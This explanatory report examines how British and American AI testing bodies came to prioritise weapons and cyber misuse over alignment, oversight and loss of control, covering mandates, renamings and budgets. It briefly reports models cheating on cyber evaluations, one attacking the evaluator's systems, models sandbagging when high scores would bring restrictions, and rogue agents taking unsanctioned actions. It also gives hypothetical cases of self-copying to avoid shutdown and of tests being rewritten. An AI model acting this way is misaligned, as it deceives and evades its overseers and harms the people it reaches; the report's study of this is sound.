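# How a focus on AI misuse has shaped government AI safety priorities

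## What does it mean for a government to put AI misuse first?

Since 2023 the British and American governments have each run a public body that tests the most advanced AI models, usually by agreement with the companies that build them. Each of these general-purpose models can hold a conversation, write software and summarise research papers. When a company connects one to outside tools, it can also work through a long task as an "agent", with little human supervision. Governments worry about several kinds of harm from such systems, but they have given most prominence to misuse, especially by people who want help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

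A government puts AI misuse first when it prioritizes weapons and cyber misuse over other AI risks in its mandates, tests and spending. It can still fund work on those other risks.

### The two testing bodies

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading models, informs policymakers and looks for technical solutions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years.

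The American body has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took the milder view that the core mission would continue under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Since autumn 2026 the body has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't imply a new kind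 of machine (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). "The US centre" is a simpler label for the body under all three names.

The US centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has no permanent head.

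Neither body can block a model on its own authority. The US centre works through what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as voluntary agreements with developers, and AISI can share its findings with companies and ministers but cannot give orders. If either finds something alarming, it is up to the company or another part of government to act. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under a binding law, the AI Act.

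### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing fake letter from a bank. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. For example, if a programmer tells a coding assistant to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the assistant rewrites the tests instead, the program is still broken even though nobody wanted that.

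In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to prevent severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is. They separate the two because measures against bad people differ a good deal from measures against a badly behaving system. They define misalignment rather narrowly, requiring that the system in some sense "knows" it is acting against its developer's wishes. If an agent burns out a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, they classify that as a mistake rather than misalignment.

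Loss of control is the gravest of the three and the most disputed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an AI office assistant told to keep a company's website running might copy itself onto rented computers before the staff switch it off, until nobody can find all the copies. For this to happen, a system must have the necessary capabilities and a propensity to use them against human control, and someone must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities, based on evidence published before December 2025, and so before the agent incidents of summer 2026. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some expect monitoring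 to catch dangerous behaviour in time, and others take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

The definition of loss of control is unsettled. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess and mitigate it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that the code's does not imply that the loss is permanent. They propose three degrees, from a "deviation" that people contain fairly easily to a permanent catastrophe. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether a runaway agent caught within hours counts as a loss-of-control event, without either being wrong.

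These categories overlap. A person may deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control, so that misuse leads to loss of control. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hacking is the overlap that matters most for policy, because the skill that lets a criminal break into a hospital's network would also let an uncontrolled system break into the servers it needs to keep running.

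*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that compromise the limits set by the operator. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments has caused a control incident without any hacking, while an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions has not caused one, because someone did instruct it.

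A misuse-first approach is harder to recognise than it sounds, because tests of hacking skill are relevant to both misuse and rogue agents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. These tests measure a model's hacking skill, but they don't show whether an agent will follow its instructions.

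### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the choice, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also uses the words *can* and *tends to* for this contrast.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference between ability and propensity mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from a standard model in educational testing, where the probability that a system succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success, but a system can have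 too much of a propensity as well as too little. They therefore give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, let θ stand for the strength of the propensity, and make the probability of success proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), which is high between the limits and low outside them. For example, suppose a system must choose between a certain 10 dollars, an even chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth most on average, so a system can fail by being reckless enough to choose the third or timid enough to choose the first.

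They tried this on six families of language models, using prompts to strengthen or weaken each model's tendencies. They found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and were induced on purpose. A tendency to deceive that a model picked up in training, and might conceal, would be much harder to measure.

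The results of capability tests also depend on a model's propensities more than they appear to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A low score can therefore mean that the model could not do the task or that it did not try. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A high score can also mislead if the model cheated.

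AISI's own cyber evaluations suggest that a model's behaviour does not simply follow from its capability. In these evaluations, a model has to hack into a simulated network to find a "flag", which is a hidden string of characters. The rules put some systems and methods out of bounds. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to check the records of these attempts. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by looking up solutions online or attacking a computer outside the exercise. One model, stuck on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI concluded that the details of training strongly affect the behaviour. The monitor may have missed some attempts,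 and AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone.

So a model could be too poor at hacking to worry misuse testers and still ignore its limits whenever they got in its way. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". It says alignment failures were partly to blame for a July 2026 incident in which models took unsanctioned actions against real people during a hacking test.

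A model can also fail in the opposite way, since a perfectly obedient system would obey a terrorist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they hold that alignment need not do so in principle. Their argument concerns future and far more general systems, but the same logic applies to a present-day chatbot, because reliably following instructions doesn't protect against harmful ones.

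### Guarding against users and overseeing the model

The remedies differ in much the same way. Safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account checks, stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Oversight is how people watch, correct and stop an AI system. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing a model for worrying propensities before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

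Shah and colleagues show how much DeepMind's plans for misuse and misalignment differ. Against misuse, DeepMind plans to train models to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious users, restrict risky abilities to vetted customers and protect the weights from theft. Against misalignment, it first tries to train a model with the right aims, and then, in case that fails, treats the model as an untrusted insider. Both plans include monitoring, but the misuse plan monitors for malicious users and the misalignment plan for a misbehaving model. A filter on dangerous requests would not stop a bookkeeping agent that receives an ordinary instruction and then moves money without permission. Refusals are also unreliable against misalignment because they depend on the model's cooperation, which a misaligned model may not give.

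Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, concludes from this that oversight is increasingly important while alignment remains unsolved.

### Three claims about the effects

Whether putting misuse first did any damage depends on three claims, which need different evidence.

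One claim is that governments directed money, hiring and testing agreements towards the risks of weapons and cyberattacks because they had named these as the priority. Job advertisements, the terms of the agreements and budgets broken down by risk could support this, most strongly if spending moved after the priority changed. The claim would look weak if the split of spending stayed the same when priorities changed. It would also be weaker if something else determined where resources went, such as companies granting access for some tests and refusing it for others. Spending is hard to classify, because a hacking test could count towards either misuse or loss of control.

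Critics can also charge that the focus on misuse produced an illusion of coverage, the belief that a model or policy is safe overall because it passed tests for only some risks. The evidence for this is in what people said and decided. In December 2025 the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* described safeguards as protections that "make sure AI behaves as intended". It then cited the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, which had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But resistance to jailbreaks protects against users who want dangerous help, which is a much narrower goal than making AI behave as intended. Still, a loose phrase in a press release is weak evidence, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), on the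 same research, lists autonomous behaviour alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry. A release decision or ministerial assurance based on misuse results alone would be much stronger evidence. The charge would be weaker if officials published the limits of their tests or withheld a verdict until they had evidence on behaviour.

The strongest claim is that putting misuse first left alignment and oversight with too little attention or money. Anyone who makes it has to show both a shortfall and crowding out, meaning that work on misuse reduced what alignment and oversight received. Good evidence would be staff moving from alignment research to weapons testing under a fixed budget. If both kinds of work grew together, crowding out is less likely, though the shortfall could still be real. AISI lists alignment and control among its research areas alongside cyber misuse, which rules out only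 the extreme version of the claim, that Britain ignored them. Another possible explanation is that the science was immature. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that AI evaluation in general, not only in government, has concentrated on capabilities, and they attribute the slow progress on propensities mainly to the lack of a proper formal model. Even a government that strongly wanted to test for alignment might therefore have found few mature tests to run. To establish crowding out, a critic would need cases where officials passed over a usable test or a fundable research programme in favour of work on misuse.

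## How did official mandates come to name weapons and cyberattacks first?

Weapons and cyberattacks headed the official lists of AI risks almost from the start. In late 2023, when the British and American governments first set out their plans for testing advanced AI, both also told officials to study social harms, such as discrimination, and systems that might escape human control. Over the next three years, both governments removed most of the social harms from their testing bodies' work. British ministers kept loss of control in AISI's remit, usually listed after weapons and cyberattacks, while American officials stopped naming it in the orders and mandates that govern testing.

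### The founding texts of 2023

AISI's founding document is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament that November. It gave the institute a very broad mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and a scope that covered both safety and security.

DSIT expected the institute's early tests to cover four areas. The first was "dual-use capabilities" that criminals or hostile states could use to cause harm, such as hacking, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and weapons acquisition. The second was societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. The third was the strength of safeguards, which could already be broken by determined users. The last was loss of control, where testers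 would look at whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene. DSIT referred to "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, so the remit included propensity evaluations as well as capability evaluations. It also said that AISI would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

A risk listed last isn't necessarily the least important. BusinessCloud reported from the launch that AISI's testing would cover risks ranging from biased and misleading output to a complete loss of human control over AI, which it described as extreme but very unlikely. Later documents dropped or moved down the risks at both ends of that range.

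A few days earlier, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden had signed the American counterpart, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), usually known as Executive Order 14110. The order covered much more than testing. Its eight principles addressed workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as security, and its opening paragraph listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and job losses among the dangers of irresponsible use.

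The order's key term for the most advanced systems was "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gave three examples of such a risk: a model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Any one of these was enough, so a model that was bad at hacking could still qualify if it was good at deceiving its overseers. A model with safeguards could also qualify, because the definition depended on what the model could do without them.

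Developers of these models had to report to the government on their training runs, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order provisionally set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ calculations used in training for most models, but at 10²³, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It did not lower the threshold for models that might deceive their overseers.

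Loss of control had equal standing with misuse in the order's definition, but misuse was more prominent in its instructions to agencies. Biden told the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to create benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". He told the Energy Department to build tools for assessing nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats.

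President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This ended the American definition that included evasion of human control, more than four months before the word "Safety" was removed from the US centre's name.

### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He pointed to crimes that had already happened, including the theft of $25 million by attackers who impersonated bank officials with live deepfake video. He also cited the institute's findings that AI models had reached PhD-level performance on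 sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. His economic argument was that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

The institute would no longer deal with some of the social harms on its original list. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been one of the four testing priorities in 2023, but free speech had not. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with these matters. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported work on bias and discrimination, and a separate AI assurance programme promoted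 responsible adoption across the economy. The government was therefore still working on bias, but no longer through the body that tests the leading models. Kyle did not explain what would happen to AISI's work on psychological harm or privacy, which were also on the 2023 list.

The misuse remit grew at the same time. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes including fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Neither crime had been among the examples in 2023. He also announced that AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess the scientific capabilities of advanced models.

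The announcements varied in how much prominence they gave to loss of control. In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Ten days later, in the letter to Onwurah, his opening examples were all forms of misuse. He waited until near the end to include a warning from the first *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves". *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, repeated the warning and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

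The press release did not mention loss of control, which may have affected how outsiders understood the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, which quoted the release at length, concluded that AISI would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, a much narrower job than the one Kyle had described.

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also said that the focus had been on security from the start. The 2023 document did put misuse at the top, but it also included bias in one of its four priorities, which contradicts their account. Perhaps Kyle and Hogarth were describing how the staff had actually spent their time, which the document doesn't show.

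There may also have been a diplomatic motive. At a summit in Paris that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which Infosecurity Magazine saw as an earlier sign of the new strategy. The timing suggests a connection, but Kyle did not give diplomacy as a reason.

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the new direction for reasons other than the decision on bias. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. Khlaaf argued that such systems could themselves endanger national security, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate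 these risks, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready. Khlaaf's proposed remedy was independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

This criticism concerns how well the government would test, not which risks it had left out. The government gave it some substance by announcing an agreement with the AI company Anthropic, in the same press release, on using AI in public services and the wider economy. A different unit of government was responsible for that agreement, but AISI also relies on cooperation from the companies whose models it tests. However, DSIT had said in 2023 that AISI would not certify any system as safe. This answers the worry about a formal clearance, although a minister or a military buyer could still treat a set of passed tests as a clearance.

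### The American renaming

The US centre nearly kept "Safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the Trump administration planned to use that name, and that an early draft of the announcement gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, the administration chose Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

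Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reasons were quite different from Kyle's. Kyle had presented security as a reason for testing AI, but Lutnick also accused others of using security as an excuse to regulate it. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

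Lutnick nevertheless gave the centre a security mandate. Its staff would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They would also help write voluntary standards, compare American AI with adversaries' AI, work with defence and intelligence agencies, and oppose foreign regulation the administration considered burdensome.

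The examples had barely changed since Biden's order, which also picked out cybersecurity and biosecurity. But Biden had asked for benchmarks of capabilities through which AI "could cause harm", while Lutnick asked for a focus on risks that were "demonstrable". That wording makes work on loss of control harder to justify. Testers can show directly that a model finds flaws in software, but to show that a future system would resist human control, they have to argue from the behaviour of weaker systems in artificial settings. The wording doesn't forbid such work, since "such as" leaves the list open and an experiment in which a model deceives its overseers might well count as a demonstration.

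Another of the centre's tasks comes closer to misalignment. Lutnick told its staff to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when it receives a secret signal. Testers looking for one have to examine what a model does when nobody expects it to misbehave, and propensity evaluations could examine the same thing in American models. The mandate lists the task under foreign threats, but hidden misbehaviour could also arise by accident in training.

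FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, agreed with MacKenzie that the centre had much the same role under a new name. Carvao disagreed, seeing less concern for long-term risks and public accountability. Both views fit the documents fairly well, since testing for cyber and biological risks continued but the centre's new mandate did not explicitly include longer-term dangers.

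The centre's latest name has made less difference. It follows from an order on federal terminology that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the change to Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he was already complaining about in July 2025. NIST now publishes the centre's tasks with "SI" in place of "AI" and almost no other changes. The sentence about demonstrable risks still has the same three examples.

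### Weapons and control in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published a national strategy for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the strategy recommended the Commerce Department keep working with developers to understand national security risks, particularly the spread of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the strategy's recognition that the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks", including cyberattacks.

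The strategy also included work that bears on alignment and oversight. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, run a research programme with the US centre and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), systems for controlling AI, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make it fail. The administration planned to prioritise all three in its next national research strategy. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things.

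The argument for this research was mainly that it would make AI more useful. Experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Solving the problem would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. The White House's official list of headings in *America's AI Action Plan* places interpretability and control under accelerating innovation, and evaluations of national security risks and investment in biosecurity under international diplomacy and security.

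The same research can serve both purposes. A tool that helps a general trust a targeting system might also reveal that a model is hiding something from its developer. But a programme justified by military usefulness would probably focus on systems the armed forces want to buy, and might give less attention to a commercial model that seems to work well.

The strategy also addressed social harms. It recommended research and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, led largely by the Labor Department, and measures against the use of deepfakes as evidence in court. As in Britain, these tasks mostly went to officials outside the body that tests advanced models.

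### A definition based on hacking skill alone

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Much of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but it also introduced a category of advanced AI called the "covered frontier model". It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model enters the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, decides whether a model has reached that threshold.

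The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, because it gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. The public therefore knows what kind of ability counts, but not how much of it a model must have to be covered.

A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under Trump's definition, though Biden's would have included it if it was large and general enough. Trump's definition would also exclude a model that was skilled at deceiving its overseers but poor at hacking. Developers may choose whether to give the government early access to a covered model, whereas Biden required them to report.

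The order mentions AI agents only as tools of criminals. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order has no provision for an agent that breaks in without being told to.

Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department led the work on testing standards and company reports. Trump instead put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the new scheme and asked them to consult Commerce.

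The order is only part of American policy on AI risk. It selects models by their cyber capabilities because it is about cybersecurity, and the US centre's mandate to evaluate biological and chemical risks remains in force. Even so, the Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum requiring national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". As in the Action Plan, the government wants the AI it uses itself to be controllable.

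### What narrowed and what did not

The table shows which risks each government named in its main documents.

| Document | Misuse named | Loss of control named | Social harms named |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes: CBRN and cyber | Yes: evasion of human control, self-replication | Yes: bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses and others |
| DSIT, AISI's founding document, November 2023 | Yes, first: cyber, biology, chemistry, disinformation | Yes, fourth of four testing priorities | Yes, second of four testing priorities |
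| Kyle, letter on the UK renaming, February 2025 | Yes, first: chemical and biological weapons, cyber, fraud, child sexual abuse | Yes, near the end: risks "from the models themselves" | Only to exclude bias and free speech |
| U.S. Department of Commerce, US renaming, June 2025 | Yes: cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons | No | No |
| *America's AI Action Plan*, July 2025 | Yes: CBRN, explosives and cyber | Indirectly: research on control, to make AI more usable | Yes: job losses and deepfakes, mostly for other bodies |
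| White House, Order 14409, June 2026 | Yes: cyber only | No | No |

Social harms most clearly lost priority, since neither the British nor the American testing body now has an explicit mandate to study bias or discrimination. Britain widened its list of misuse risks to include fraud and child sexual abuse, while the United States took a narrower approach and based its newest category of advanced model on hacking ability alone.

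The wording of the mandates only partly reflects the work done on loss of control. AISI kept the subject in its research agenda after the renaming. The first grant fund under its new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work that included "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The AI Security Institute's current official description, which places it in the Cabinet Office rather than DSIT, defines its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without putting any risk first.

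American staff have also gone further than their mandate requires. The US centre has published research on models that cheat in evaluations, and it helped to write the 2026 guidance on control incidents. NIST lists that guidance alongside the centre's draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, which is central to misuse testing. The words "such as" in the mandate allow both kinds of work. But if a future secretary of commerce asked why staff were testing American models for deception, they could not cite a sentence in the mandate that tells them to, as they could for cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

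## Where did the money and the staff go?

Neither government has published how much its testing body spends on each risk. The budgets show only each body's total funding, so the best public evidence of how the money is used comes from hiring notices, job titles and requests for more funding. Judging by these, the US centre sought expertise in cyberattacks and biology but did not advertise for expertise in alignment. AISI is several times larger, and its published research areas are more evenly divided.

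### The two budgets

AISI had £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, with the stated aim "to maintain current operations". Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports the same four-year total, £240 million.

Ministers had renamed the institute months earlier and given it new work on criminal misuse and new joint work with the defence laboratory. Under a flat budget, the money for new work has to come out of something else, so work on misuse could crowd out work on alignment. But DSIT's plan shows AISI's budget as a single line, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

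The US centre gets much less. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains in its case for a larger budget that the centre also had a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. Counting half of that loan brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

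The loan is unusual in having a recorded purpose, which was to evaluate models' "dual-use capabilities", test safeguards and help federal agencies adopt AI securely. It made up about a third of the centre's money in 2026, and much of its purpose concerned misuse. IFP notes that the loan predates the centre's 2025 renaming, so the new mandate can't have been the reason for it.

News reports differ on how much more funding AISI has than the US centre. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's. The reports used different figures for the centre, and probably for AISI too.

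At the October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, £66 million is worth $89 million and £60 million is worth $80 million. Transformer counted the loan, and $89 million divided by $15 million is 5.9. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress, and $80 million divided by $10 million is 8. Both ratios were reasonable when they appeared. In July the centre still had the loan, and AISI's website listed its funding as £66 million a year. By November the loan period was over and AISI's planned budget had fallen to £60 million.

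The gap is even wider relative to each government's budget. IFP calculates that the centre would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its budget on AI evaluation as Britain does.

IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing. A team that small can't cover every risk in depth, so its choice of priorities matters more than AISI's.

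The renaming doesn't seem to have changed the centre's regular funding, which was already $10 million a year in mid-2025. Any money the new mandate moved towards weapons and cyber testing came from a budget that stayed about the same size.

### NIST's other AI money

The centre's budget is easily confused with NIST's much larger budget for AI research. According to Federal Budget IQ, the explanatory statement accompanying the 2026 spending law set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for the centre. This wording does not guarantee the centre a minimum amount.

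NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million and 93 positions for AI in 2026. It lists $11 million of this as the centre's base budget, slightly more than the amount in the explanatory statement. That leaves about $45 million for other work.

Some of that other work concerns the social harms that the centre's mandate leaves out. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described how its Information Technology Laboratory measures the trustworthiness of AI systems, evaluates deepfakes and helps organisations assess the good and bad effects of the AI they deploy. The centre's budget for testing advanced models is about a fifth of the $56 million, and most of NIST's AI work happens outside the centre.

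### The case for a larger American centre

NIST asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million in 2027, the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million for the centre, apparently because it includes an adjustment for inflation.

The request justifies the extra money by citing growing demand for tests of commercial AI, "including for cybersecurity and chemical/biological-related threats". It also mentions studying Chinese models and overall AI progress. Yet NIST proposed to cut its own cybersecurity and privacy programme by $4.5 million and its biotechnology programme by $20.4 million. The administration was putting money into testing AI for these dangers, not into cybersecurity or biology in general.

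NIST divided the requested increase into two parts, the closest thing to a published breakdown. It wanted $11 million for rapid tests of AI systems' performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million was for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, repeats this division, which is by activity rather than by risk. A model's tendency to deceive its overseers might count as a vulnerability, but the request doesn't mention deception, alignment or loss of control.

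NIST proposed to judge the larger centre by how many evaluation reports it published. The target was eight in 2027, rising to twelve a year from 2029, compared with four or five a year without the increase. In June 2026, while the request was still before Congress, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

A separate bill, the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give the centre a basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The director's first duty would be to improve the security of AI systems and "reduce any risk of misuse" from seven listed threats, including jailbreaks, tampering and the theft of models. The director would also arrange voluntary evaluations of risks to national and economic security,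 including cyber and CBRN risks.

The bill also includes standards for the reliability and interpretability of AI systems, and it would let the director evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system". But it does not mention alignment or loss of control. A director who wanted to study either could legally do so, but would have to find the money after meeting the duties the bill spells out.

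The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much was needed.

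House procedure was also an obstacle, according to Transformer's sources, because a bill cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Obernolte still thought more was needed. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he put the figure close to $100 million at the time of a hearing in January.

Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment on hiring. The bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules. The centre competes with AI companies for such experts, and IFP believes that senior researchers and team leaders would need more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

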